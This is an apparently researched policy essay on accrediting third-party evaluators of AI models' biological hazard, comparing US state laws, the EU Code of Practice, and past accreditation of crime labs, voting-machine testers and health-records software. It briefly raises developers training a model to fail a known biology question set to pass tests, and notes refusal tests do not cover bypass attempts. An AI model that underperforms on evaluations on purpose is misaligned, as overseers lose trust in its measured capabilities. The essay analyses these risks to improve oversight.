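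California's SB 813 creates a designation called "independent verification organisation". By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish what applicants have to submit, the criteria for judging them, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Nine days after signing the bill, Governor Newsom ordered the agency to finish by 1 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

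The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), leaves the choice of test to the applicant. An organisation seeking the designation must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency then considers whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable metrics and methods. It must also consider existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency could reject an applicant whose biology test looked weak, but it does not have to publish its own test or ask for evidence that the applicant's test works.

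The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the law in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* as ensuring that verifiers "use credible methodologies". The statute does not require this, although the agency could when it writes the criteria.

An earlier version of the bill would have given the state more control. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a seven-member commission that would have written two kinds of standard, a minimum for complying with state law and a more demanding one based on emerging best practice. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to judge standards for every use of AI, and that established standards bodies draw on thousands of specialists over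 many years. The objection is fair. In biology, for example, NIST has far greater resources than the commission would have had and still has not produced a hazard standard. The enacted law has no commission, so seven generalists will not have to write a biology test, but an agency without specialists may still have to judge one that an applicant has written.

A designation attests that the organisation has "demonstrated expertise" in assessing AI risks and identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. It does not attest that a method is valid or that a model is safe, and the agency must state on its website that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system. Unlike an accreditation, a designation has no defined scope, so an organisation with experts in chatbots for children and one with a team of virologists could hold the same title unless the agency decides to limit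 each designation to a subject. The statute sets no expiry date, though each verifier must report its methods, funding and governance changes to the agency and the legislature every year.

The law leaves the procedure for withdrawal to the agency but lists what it must consider:

- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or disclosures;
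- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that reasonably calls the verifier's integrity, objectivity or competence into question;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

Using an undemanding biology test is not a listed ground for withdrawing accreditation. The agency might treat such a test as evidence of incompetence, but without an agreed method for comparing tests, it would have trouble defending that decision on appeal. It could much more easily withdraw accreditation from a verifier that hid a payment or lost its records.

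### The register of auditors

AB 1405 deals with a lower tier. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency. To register, an auditor must submit a description of its services, any accreditations it holds and a standard operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, such as those of ISO and NIST. According to Mondaq, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, have a financial interest that would impair their objectivity, or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

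A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of how well a model troubleshoots virology experiments is probably outside this definition, because it examines the model's abilities rather than the company's controls. If so, SecureBio could keep testing models in California without registering. But an audit firm that checked whether a developer had followed its own biosecurity procedures would have to register if state law required those procedures.

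SB 813 does not mention biology, and the AB 1405 requirements that Mondaq describes apply to audits on any subject. However, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and its definition of those risks includes expert-level help with making biological weapons. A covered audit could check whether a developer had followed its framework. But the developer writes the framework, including the tests and the results that would trigger action, so the audit would not assess whether the framework was adequate.

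California does not require developers of advanced models to buy either service. But Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that SB 1119, signed on 10 September, requires independent child-safety audits of chatbot operators.

### Outside checks without a list of approved checkers

Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill as the Illinois legislature passed it. Auditors get access to all the material reasonably necessary for their work. They must report whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and why, how good its internal controls are, and the audit methods used. The developer publishes a summary.

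The Illinois bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for financial controls, and an auditor could apply them to a developer's records, but there is no generally accepted standard for biological hazard. The bill largely copies California's 2025 act, so it probably covers biology in the same way, through the definition of catastrophic risk. An auditor could then find that a company ran the virology tests it had promised without judging whether they were the right tests. This is close to verifying claims under ISO/IEC 17029, and a competent auditor could do it now.

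Virginia has ordered a feasibility study before deciding on a scheme, so it has no designated verifiers and no tests for them to run.

Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to assess four specified risks, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. With some exceptions, they must bring in "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators for each risk as well as doing their own tests. These evaluators need significant expertise in the subject, experience in testing models and adequate information security. A general audit firm would have to hire specialists to qualify for biology, so the code is more demanding on this point than SB 813.

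The developer decides which evaluators qualify. It can go without one if it searches early and finds nobody suitable, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable. With so few evaluators of biological AI, developers may well use this exception in good faith. A second exception covers models at least as safe as one already assessed. In biology, that comparison would depend heavily on benchmark scores, with all their weaknesses. European officials could question the developer's choices, but they have no accreditation certificate to consult.

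The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is looser still. The heads of six technology companies pledged internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord has no legal force. None of these three main pledges is specific to biology, and each company can choose its auditor and agree with it on what to examine. Mondaq's account of California's new laws describes the executives as endorsing self-regulation over government oversight.

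| Scheme | Who recognises the evaluator | Who chooses the test | Is biology named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK roadmap and consortium | Nobody yet; a register of individuals may follow | Not addressed | No |
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | The applicant proposes it | No |
| California AB 1405 | The same agency, by registration | The auditor, in its operating procedure | No, but audits can reach it through other state laws |
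| Illinois SB 315 | No state approval of individual auditors | The developer's framework sets the tests; the auditor checks compliance | Probably, through the definition of catastrophic risk |
| Virginia | No scheme yet | No scheme yet | No scheme yet |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer judges whether an evaluator qualifies | The evaluator, within the code's general requirements | Yes |
| White House accord | Nobody | The developer and its auditor | Not in the main pledges |

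### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Under SB 813 as it stood in 2025, a developer whose model was certified by a private "multi-stakeholder research organization" would have been legally presumed to have taken reasonable care if someone sued over harm from the model's output. The plaintiff would have had to overcome that presumption. Hopkins and colleagues objected that developers would seek out the organisation with the least stringent requirements, a practice they called forum shopping.

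A developer gains from shopping for a lenient verifier only if a lenient verdict benefits it and verifiers are free to reach different verdicts. The enacted law has made that benefit much smaller. It replaces the presumption with a provision that the fact of an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Mondaq's guide to the auditing laws calls the provision's exact meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A court might well have considered the audit even without this provision.

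The provision may not apply in biology. It covers only an audit "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter", so the agency would first have to identify a standard for biological evaluation. It could choose a reporting standard such as STREAM, but then a complete report on a poor test would give a developer some protection. The provision also refers only to whether an audit took place, not to its result. A company with a critical report could cite the audit in court, but the plaintiff would then cite the criticisms, so the company would still prefer a mild report.

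Verifiers remain free to differ, since each proposes its own methods. Suppose that six designated organisations have different biology tests, and that each test has a 15% chance of clearing a model that deserves concern. A developer that picks one at random has a 15% chance of getting its model cleared. If it can try all six and use the most favourable report, and the tests err independently, the chance is:

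1 − 0.85⁶ ≈ 62%

Real tests would not be fully independent, because evaluators use many of the same benchmarks, so the true figure would be lower. But a developer would not need to pay for six audits to find a lenient one. Verifiers must file yearly summaries of their methods with the agency and the legislature, and if these become public, a developer could compare them before hiring anyone. Even a small difference in method can change the result. For example, a developer that wanted to report no increase in capability from o1 to o3 would have chosen OpenAI's single-answer version of the virology test over SecureBio's version, and a verifier could have defended using it.

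The rules on payment help only partly. A verifier may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the result. This prevents the most direct financial pressure, but a verifier that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. AB 1405's independence rules are similarly limited, because an auditor with no financial interest in the client can still use an easy test.

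The objection therefore applies less strongly to the enacted law than to the bill Hopkins and colleagues criticised. It is also untested, since the agency has yet to designate a verifier. Hopkins and colleagues propose that the government write the biosecurity standards first, which would leave verifiers much less room to differ. But if certificates then protected companies from claims, as they expect, certificates would be more valuable, and developers would have a stronger reason to shop for a lenient verifier than under the enacted SB 813. Only the quality of the standard would stop them. Even with a fixed set of questions, a developer would have reason to prefer the evaluator who put the least effort into elicitation.

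If all six verifiers use the same test and it misses a dangerous model, they all clear it. Using different tests would be an advantage if the public could see every result, since on average about five of the six verifiers would flag the model in the example. SB 813 does not require developers to disclose the audits they commission. Requiring them to report every audit, including any they stopped early, would remove much of the benefit of shopping for a verifier. The agency could introduce this rule before there is an agreed biology test, if its powers extend that far. Those powers mainly concern verifiers, so it might have to put the duty on them instead, for example by requiring each verifier to report every engagement it begins.

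## Fields that accredited testers before their methods were validated

California will invite verifiers to apply for official designation before there is an agreed test for biological hazard in AI models. In the United States, crime laboratories, voting machine testers and certifiers of medical records software also gained official recognition while their methods were unproven or unfinished.

Accrediting testers before their methods are validated reverses the usual order. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, interviewed experts in sectors such as aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. According to its *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), certification was consistently one of the last parts of a governance system to mature. CDEI still recommended discussing certification early, so that a scheme and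 its standards could develop together.

### Crime laboratories

Forensic examiners compare a trace from a crime scene, such as a fingerprint or the marks on a bullet, with a sample from a suspect, and judge whether the two have the same source. Many US crime laboratories were already accredited when the National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) examined the science behind this work. The report concluded that only DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person consistently and with high certainty. Marone (2009), then head of Virginia's forensic science department, testified to Congress that crime laboratories had themselves urged it to request the study.

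The National Research Council called for mandatory accreditation and certification as well as better science. Accreditation and certification were easier to act on. The Subcommittee on Forensic Science, a White House group, responded with *Strengthening the Forensic Sciences* (2014), which has chapters on certifying staff, proficiency testing and a code of ethics. In 2015 President Obama asked PCAST, his council of science advisers, what else scientists could do. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) found that the field needed clear scientific standards for the validity of forensic methods, and that specific methods needed to be checked against them.

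PCAST distinguished a method's foundational validity, meaning that studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, from its validity as applied by a particular examiner in a particular case. Fingerprint comparison depends on human judgement, so researchers cannot tell how accurate it is from the written procedure. They have to give examiners many pairs of prints whose sources the researchers know, and count the mistakes. PCAST found only two properly designed studies of this kind. The table shows how often examiners in each study wrongly matched prints from different people, excluding comparisons they called inconclusive.

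| Study | False matches | Observed rate | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI study | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade police study | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade, without 35 apparent clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 1 in 137 | 1 in 73 |

The upper limit is the highest true error rate at which a study would still have a 5% chance of finding so few mistakes. Juries had long heard that fingerprint comparison was close to infallible. PCAST accepted the method as valid if examiners told courts about these error rates. It added that errors might be more common in real cases, because the examiners in the studies knew they were taking a test.

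PCAST rejected bite mark analysis because examiners could not reliably identify who had made a mark, and did not even agree consistently on whether an injury was a human bite. It thought the method had poor prospects and advised against spending much on improving it. Dentists do most of this work and are credentialed as individuals, so the failure of bite mark analysis is stronger evidence against relying on professional certification than against accrediting laboratories.

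A section of PCAST's report is headed "Neither Experience nor Professional Practices Can Substitute for Foundational Validity", and PCAST counted accreditation among those practices, along with certification, written protocols and codes of ethics. An accredited laboratory may have well-trained examiners who follow the same protocol and keep excellent records, but none of this shows how often they are wrong. Long experience does not show it either, because examiners seldom learn who really left a print. Proficiency tests can help if they are hard enough to expose errors, but the president of the leading American provider of such tests, whom PCAST quoted, had said publicly that the field favoured easy ones.

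The National District Attorneys Association (2016) disputed the logic of PCAST's report. The FBI (2016) argued that PCAST had devised its own criteria for validity and overlooked published studies that met them. The objection to the criteria has some force because scientists can reasonably disagree about which study designs to accept, and evaluators of biological AI would have the same disagreement. PCAST (2017) reported in an addendum that it had asked for any studies it had missed and that the Department of Justice had none to add.

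PCAST recommended that NIST keep evaluating the validity of forensic methods and that the attorney general ensure prosecutors use only valid ones. PCAST could only advise, so accredited laboratories did not have to stop using a method because of PCAST's findings. Accreditation can still help a crime laboratory, since an assessor can find untrained staff or poor records. But a jury may hear "accredited laboratory" and think that someone has checked that the method is valid.

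### Voting machines

The National Association of State Election Directors used to accredit the three laboratories that tested American voting machines, Ciber, Wyle and SysTest. Manufacturers hired and paid the laboratories, which disclosed little about any flaws they found. In 2002 Congress created the Election Assistance Commission to take over accreditation, with NIST assessing the laboratories and recommending those that qualified.

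NIST could not finish its first assessments before the November 2006 elections, so the EAC set up an interim accreditation programme for the three existing laboratories. Hancock (2007), in *Testimony Before the U.S. Election Assistance Commission*, described the programme as following the same international standards that NIST used. According to the EAC's *Interim Accreditation*, a laboratory with this status could test machines only against the 2002 federal standards.

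Voting-machine testing therefore had written standards for the product, which biology lacks. But *Elections* (2008), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, repeats the office's 2005 finding that the standards were not sufficient to ensure secure and reliable machines. The laboratories also had to turn the standards into tests, and at least one laboratory had not done so properly.

Freeman (2006), in *Interim Accreditation Independent Test Authorities (ITA) Assessment Report*, described a July 2006 visit to Wyle and Ciber on behalf of the US Election Assistance Commission. Wyle tested the devices that recorded votes, and Ciber tested the software that combined the results. Ciber had no standard test methods and used either the manufacturer's own tests or new ones written for each product. Its reports had too little detail for a reader to tell whether the testing was complete. A comparison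 of the two companies' reports showed that sometimes neither had run a required test because each expected the other to do it. Ciber had written new quality procedures the year before but was not following them.

Wyle and SysTest received interim accreditation within a few weeks, and Ciber did not. *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER's application* (Wilkey, 2007) reports that the EAC told Ciber to develop standardised tests and stop relying on manufacturers' test plans. The interim programme quickly found faults in a company that had tested voting machines since 1997 under the earlier accreditation.

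The EAC did not tell the public that it had barred Ciber, which had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems. Drew (2007), in *Citing Problems, U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting*, revealed the decision in the *New York Times* on 4 January 2007, about two months after voters had used machines that Ciber had tested. EAC officials told Drew that they had not tried to find out whether Ciber's weaknesses had caused problems with particular machines.

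Ciber said that its testing was sound and that it had only failed to document it as the EAC wanted. But Freeman found that some tests had never taken place, which counts against this defence. New York had hired Ciber to test machines the state might buy. In September 2006 the state's consultant criticised a Ciber plan that specified no methods for most of the security requirements, and in January the state told the company to stop testing, according to IT World Canada.

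The EAC never ruled on whether Ciber had fixed its methods. It received NIST's first list of laboratories in January 2007 and closed the interim programme soon afterwards. It kept reviewing Ciber's application until two of the laboratory's staff left for Wyle. In June it ended the review because Ciber had not reported a change in key staff, as it explained to state officials (EAC, 2007). Ciber won full accreditation in October 2008 on NIST's recommendation, and the EAC arranged to observe its testing on site (EAC, *Commission Accredits Fifth Voting System Test Lab*, 2008).

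NIST's permanent accreditation programme, NVLAP, had trouble with methods too. SysTest had held full accreditation since February 2007, but NVLAP suspended it in October 2008. *NVLAP Suspends Accreditation of SysTest Labs 10-28-08* (2008) describes what eight observers, four of them involved in writing the federal standards, saw at the laboratory. Testers appeared to be running procedures for the first time, and three test methods failed because of faulty procedures, tester error or unfamiliar equipment. SysTest's staff said their policy was to validate a method while testing a customer's machine. NVLAP called this unacceptable because a laboratory that does so cannot tell a faulty machine from a faulty test.

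An evaluator of AI models could easily make the same mistake by trying out new prompts and tools on the model it was hired to judge. A low score would then be hard to interpret.

SysTest Labs (2008) disputed the suspension. NVLAP lifted it in February 2009, after the laboratory produced documented and validated methods during a second visit, according to NIST's *Reinstatement of Accreditation of SysTest Labs, Incorporated* (2009). NVLAP could insist on validation because it had a written standard to compare the tests with and sent people who knew that standard well enough to notice failures the testers had missed.

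GAO was more critical of the accreditors' own work. NIST had not set explicit qualifications for its technical assessors and drew on a small, specialised pool of people. It had assessed two of the first four laboratories with checklists that did not match the latest standards. The EAC had not defined its review steps well enough for anyone to repeat them. EAC officials said that having one person do all four reviews had kept them consistent, but GAO could not verify this because nobody had documented the steps or results. In a companion report, GAO found that laboratories and manufacturers interpreted vague certification rules differently, which helped delay systems that several states wanted for the 2008 elections. Biology has an even smaller pool of possible assessors and vaguer criteria.

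### Health records software

The US health department planned from the start to move from a temporary certification programme to a permanent one. In 2009 Congress offered doctors and hospitals payments for using certified electronic health records. The payments were to begin in 2011, so the department needed certifiers before then. *Establishment of the Temporary Certification Program for Health Information Technology* (2010), a rule from the department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, allowed the office to authorise organisations directly, without requiring them to be accredited first. Healthcare Innovation's *DC Report Permanent Certification Program Rule EHR Incentive Program* reported five such organisations in early 2011, each of which both tested and certified software.

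The rule set the temporary programme to end on 31 December 2011, or later if the permanent programme was not ready. ONC used the extension, and the temporary programme ran until October 2012. The extension clause avoided a gap in which nobody could certify software, but it also weakened the deadline. The end date was still credible because ONC had proposed both programmes together and published the permanent rule about six months after the temporary one.

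ONC's rule provided for test tools and procedures from NIST and for public feedback on them. Certifiers also had to follow ISO/IEC 17025 and accept visits from ONC, which could revoke their status. They therefore had much less freedom than verifiers will have under California's SB 813, which lets each applicant propose its own methods.

NIST could write these procedures quickly because the right answers were known. For example, one early requirement was that software capture health information in a standard coded format, so a tester could enter an invented patient's details and check whether the software stored the correct codes. The procedures were new, but they did not depend on a disputed link between a test result and a distant harm.

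ONC's *Establishment of the Permanent Certification Program for Health Information Technology* (2011) separated testing from certification, requiring laboratories to be accredited by NVLAP and certifiers by an accreditor approved by ONC. ONC would approve only one accreditor at a time, chosen by competition, according to HIT Consultant's *ONC Issues Final Rule for Permanent Certification Program Highlights* (2011). Certifiers also had to keep checking products after certifying them. A later rule, ONC (2016), covered revoking a testing laboratory's status and publishing the results of those checks. ONC still invites public comment on draft test procedures (ONC, 2024).

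Published test procedures made it easier to cheat. In 2017 the software company eClinicalWorks paid $155 million to settle US government claims about its product, without a finding of liability. One claim was that the company had programmed in only the drug codes used in the certification test, so the software passed even though it couldn't handle the full set. Training a model to fail a known set of biology questions would be the same fault. The problem with eClinicalWorks came to light because people used the software every day, and a technician who had worked with it for New York City brought the case as a whistleblower.

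### What biology lacks

The health records programme had the best outcome, followed by voting machines and then forensic science. Four features partly explain the difference, though three cases are too few to prove it.

| | Crime laboratories | Voting machines | Health records software | Biological AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated end date | None | Yes, when NIST's list was ready | Yes, with an extension clause | A scheme could set one |
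| Feedback from the field | Rare and often years late | At elections, though some errors stay hidden | Daily | Almost none |
| Narrow claim | No; examiners claimed to identify one source | Yes, the 2002 standards only | Yes, listed functions | A scheme could require one |
| Outside check on validity | Long after accreditation | Government observers watched tests | NIST procedures with public comment | None yet |

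End dates worked for the interim voting-laboratory and ONC programmes because their successors were being prepared. NIST was already assessing voting laboratories when the interim voting programme opened, and ONC had drafted its permanent programme. Nobody can say when a validated test of biological hazard will exist, so an interim scheme for biology might expire with nothing to replace it, or be extended repeatedly until people treated it as permanent.

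A narrow claim is also possible, but people may infer more than it states. Ciber's difficulties alarmed people because officials and voters had taken laboratory approval as a sign that the machines worked, which a test against the 2002 standards could not show. A developer would have a commercial reason to encourage the same mistake about a biology test.

An outside check on validity is harder to arrange. The fingerprint studies were possible because researchers could make test prints and know whose they were. Evaluators could copy part of this design by planting harmless facts in a model, but that would test only their skill at eliciting them. Someone would also have to commission the check, as a council with no stake in crime laboratories did for forensic science, and few experts on biological evaluations are as independent.

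Biology most seriously lacks frequent real outcomes that could provide feedback. If certified software loses a patient's drug list, a doctor may notice the same day. Voting machines sometimes failed to start or had trouble tallying votes, and the Election Assistance Commission required manufacturers to report breakdowns and counting errors. That feedback was incomplete because a secret ballot can hide a small error. Forensic science got its clearest feedback from DNA analysis, which could show that a convicted person was innocent.

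A bad test of biological hazard could stay in use for decades without being exposed by events. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed put the chance of a very large outbreak caused by humans at 0.3% for 2028. Suppose that this is the right yearly figure when tests work well, and that a bad test lets through models that double it to 0.6%. The chance of ten years without such an outbreak is then:

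good test: 0.997¹⁰ ≈ 97%

bad test: 0.994¹⁰ ≈ 94%

Ten years without an outbreak would be almost equally likely whether or not the hazard test worked, so they would provide very little evidence about its validity. If an outbreak happened, investigators might never learn whether an AI model had contributed, let alone which evaluator had cleared the model.

Evaluators can get some feedback on their methods by retesting old models. If a later team with better tools gets dangerous help from a model that an accredited evaluator had cleared, the original method missed something. Retesting is easiest with open-weight models, which remain available after release, and it could happen every year instead of once in a generation. It would catch weak elicitation and badly designed questions, but both teams might still be measuring the wrong thing.

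## What an evaluator could be accredited for now

An evaluator that reports on a model's biological abilities usually claims that it worked independently, kept sensitive material safe, described its work completely, carried out a particular test correctly, and elicited the model's best performance. Often it also claims to know whether the model is hazardous. To back any of these claims, an accreditation body needs a written requirement, evidence that an assessor can inspect, and a way for a poor evaluator to fail. It has these, or nearly has them, for independence, reporting and correct procedure. A shared reference model might provide them for elicitation. Nobody can yet provide them for the judgement about hazard.

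### Independence, reporting and procedure

Evaluators already have a written standard of conduct in AEF-1, and European officials are working on a way to score them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where the EU's AI Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations. The office would score evaluators on their expertise and their freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The office says its views may change as the field develops. Under the EU's code of practice, the developer now decides whether an evaluator qualifies, so even a rough public score would be an improvement.

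An assessor could find most breaches of independence in the paperwork. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that reviews safety controls it helped to design. Invoices would show the earlier design work. (Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so she gains if demand for it grows.) An assessor can also inspect security by checking who has access to the private questions and how the evaluator stores them.

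Accreditation could catch a developer that edits a report more easily than an evaluator that censors itself to be hired again. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her that they watch their words so that developers will invite them back. An assessor can compare drafts with the published report and ask why a finding disappeared, but no draft will show a finding that the evaluator never wrote down.

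To accredit an evaluator for complete reporting, an assessor could check a sample of its past reports against STREAM's criteria and the evaluator's logs. The sample need not be large. If an evaluator left out the model's settings in a fifth of its reports, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Laboratory assessors are most used to judging whether a procedure is carried out correctly. They could watch a test from start to finish, as NVLAP's observers did at SysTest, and ask the evaluator to repeat an old test on an open-weight model. A saved copy of such a model will not have changed since the first test, as a commercial model might have, so any difference beyond chance must come from the evaluator. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) list four qualities that evaluations of general-purpose models should have: internal validity, external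 validity, reproducibility and portability. Repeating the test checks reproducibility but not external validity, which is whether a result holds outside the test.

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has designed a scheme on roughly these lines, the *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, for firms that test generative AI applications. The foundation expected it to open in the third quarter of 2026. Assessors would check the services a firm claims to offer against guidelines, such as a government starter kit for testing applications built on language models. They would also look at the firm's track record, finances and capacity. The programme does not mention biology, but the approach would suit a virology question set with a written procedure.

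### Elicitation

A written procedure for elicitation goes out of date with each new generation of models. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, expected red-teaming and other exploratory work to be hard to accredit for a related reason: the evaluator is supposed to find things that nobody specified beforehand.

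An accreditation body could judge results instead of procedure if it had a reference model containing planted, harmless facts. Suppose an organiser plants 200 invented facts in a small model and recovers 180 of them using full access to the weights. Three evaluators given the same model recover 171, 153 and 99, or 95%, 85% and 55% of the organiser's figure. With a pass mark of 80%, the third evaluator fails. If a fourth evaluator recovers 189, the organiser raises its own figure, which was too low.

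This scoring avoids the unfairness in the earlier example of five evaluators, where the one that tried hardest got the worst z-score. Evaluators lose no marks for finding more, because the invented facts can only come from the model. The organiser also doesn't need a consensus, so a round could work with three participants instead of the 15 or so that chemists want.

Passing would still show only a narrow skill. Recalling a planted fact is simpler than troubleshooting an experiment, and skill with a small model may not carry over to a leading one that uses tools. Evaluators would also learn how the reference model tends to respond, so the organiser would have to train a new model for every round. I think an accreditation body could reasonably list this skill once a few rounds had shown that the same evaluators tend to do well each time, because a ranking that changed at random would reflect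 luck.

### The judgement about hazard

Laboratories often interpret their results for customers. UKAS's *Guidance on the Application of ISO/IEC 17025 Opinions and Interpretations* treats opinions as an inherent part of testing and does not allow them to be accredited as a separate activity. The laboratory also has to define clearly what its opinions cover. An evaluator therefore could not be accredited simply for having virologists who judge whether models are dangerous.

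Attaching the opinion to an accredited test does not solve the problem either. European Accreditation's *The Assessment and Accreditation of Opinions and Interpretations using ISO/IEC 17025:2005* (2015), which covered the previous edition of the standard, has accreditors study a laboratory's past opinions and watch its staff form new ones. For biological hazard, an assessor could read the old reports of a panel of virologists and observe the panel at work, but no later event would show which old opinions were right.

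Specialists in AI testing are no more confident. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR it was "very difficult" to ensure that results reveal much outside a test's specific settings. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, says safety benchmarks for the main categories of systemic risk, including chemical and biological risk, are still being developed.

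An accreditation body could accept more modest interpretations that can be checked against the data, such as "the model scored higher than the median of the 57 virologists who took the test." No available data could settle whether the model would help a novice build a weapon.

### A sample application

Suppose a small evaluator applies to have three activities included in its scope of accreditation: testing how often language models refuse dangerous biology requests, testing how well they troubleshoot laboratory work, and offering a "biological safety assessment". The accreditation body could answer as follows.

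| Line requested | Scope granted | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal benchmark | Share of prompts refused by a language model, in each prompt category, using prompt set R, version 2, and its marking guide | The evaluator measures its automatic marker's errors against human readers; each result names the model version, the interface and the dates |
| Troubleshooting benchmark | Share of questions answered correctly by a language model, using question set T, version 4, where the model must identify every correct statement | Each result states the tools, reasoning effort, number of attempts and active safeguards; the evaluator compares scores with a holdout set and joins the elicitation rounds |
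| Biological safety assessment | None | Refused |

The evaluator can validate the refusal line because people can read the answers. Suppose its automatic marker recognises 96% of real refusals and mistakes 5% of real answers for refusals. For a model that refuses 90% of prompts, the marker would report:

0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.05 ≈ 87%

Once human readers have measured the two error rates on a sample, the evaluator can correct the figure. Evaluators of biological design models usually can't correct their predictors this way when the predicted property is harmful.

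The accreditation body has to refuse the "biological safety assessment" because the application specifies no characteristic to measure, no method and no reference. The evaluator might then define a pass as refusing at least 95% of the dangerous prompts and scoring below the expert median on troubleshooting. This decision rule combines two accredited measurements, and an assessor could check that the evaluator applies it correctly. The body could list the rule under a plain name, such as "comparison with criteria A and B". It should still refuse the name "biological safety assessment", because a customer would read that as a finding about whether the model is dangerous.

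The entry for refusal testing in the scope of accreditation also has to state that it doesn't cover attempts to bypass the refusals. Otherwise, a reader may take a 90% refusal rate as a measure of how well the safeguards would withstand an attacker.

The same care has to continue in the evaluator's reports. The Standards Council of Canada (2024) describes a scope as demonstrating competence and infrastructure for services within it, and anything else in a report needs a label. ISOBudgets' *How to Create a Scope of Accreditation for ISO/IEC 17025 Laboratories*, from a firm that trains laboratories, explains that a laboratory must report work outside its scope as non-accredited, however capable it is. For an invented model M, the evaluator could write:

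- "The laboratory ran question set T, version 4, on model M, build of 30 October, with the biology filter off. The model answered 142 of 322 questions correctly (44%, 95% interval 39% to 50%)."
- "As offered to the public in the first week of November, model M refused 224 of the 249 prompts that every model should refuse (90%, 95% interval 86% to 94%)."
- "Accreditation covers these two measurements. It does not cover the model's biological hazard, later versions of the model, or its use with tools that the laboratory did not test."

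If the evaluator's virologists also think the model is dangerous, they should be free to say so. The safest place is a separate document without the accreditation mark, because readers easily miss a label marking one paragraph as unaccredited. The evaluator would not be allowed to write "accredited biological safety assessment" or "passed" anywhere.

AI Verify Foundation has drafted similar warnings for Singapore. It tells customers that accreditation does not guarantee that a system is safe, that a test applies to the system only as it was when tested, and that risks from integration with other companies' systems are not covered. Desai wants reports to state which safeguards the assessor examined and what it excluded, because customers may mistake a favourable but narrow finding for an endorsement of the whole system.

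A scope tied to version 4 of a question set would need changing as soon as version 5 came out. Accreditation bodies deal with this through flexible scopes, which let a laboratory update or add methods within agreed limits. ANSI's *Flexible Scope of Accreditation* explains that the accreditation body reviews the laboratory's competence and carries out a risk analysis before granting a flexible scope. For this evaluator, the limits might allow new questions on the same subjects, written and checked in the same way, but not a change from question sets to laboratory trials.

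### The case for starting early

Supporters of private testing often start by arguing that it reduces the burden on government. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute made Scale AI its first outside evaluator. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argues that without such testers, governments would have to build expensive facilities that probably could not meet demand. Developers could test a model once and share the result with safety institutes around the world. Scale sells testing. The agreement named mathematics, reasoning and coding as likely subjects, all less sensitive than biology.

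A private test reduces the government's work only if officials accept the result without repeating the test. They are unlikely to do so when the test measures a leading model's biological hazard, but they might for the two measurements in the sample scope. Accredited evaluators could run those on many smaller developers' models, leaving the specialists at NIST's AI centre to examine the few that score worryingly high. This would save the government less work than Scale promised. It would also help the start-ups and university teams that Hopkins and colleagues worry about, who now have little prospect of an official test.

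Accreditation might also persuade evaluators to invest. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues list it among a dozen measures governments could use to build a market for evaluations. They note that public agencies tend to avoid risk and are slow to build capacity in new fields, whereas private firms will make investments that may not bring quick returns. Hiring virologists and building secure storage are investments of this kind, and they are easier to justify if accreditation brings customers. Singapore's programme charges no fee and offers accredited firms introductions to organisations that need testers.

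Scholl, an independent policy analyst, expects private verifiers to meet the government's minimum rules and invest in competing on speed and cost, because their clients want nothing else. I think he is right about a market where developers choose their evaluators and can't tell good elicitation from bad. Publishing each evaluator's results in the elicitation rounds would let regulators, insurers and customers reward the better evaluators, although a developer might use the same results to find the weakest.

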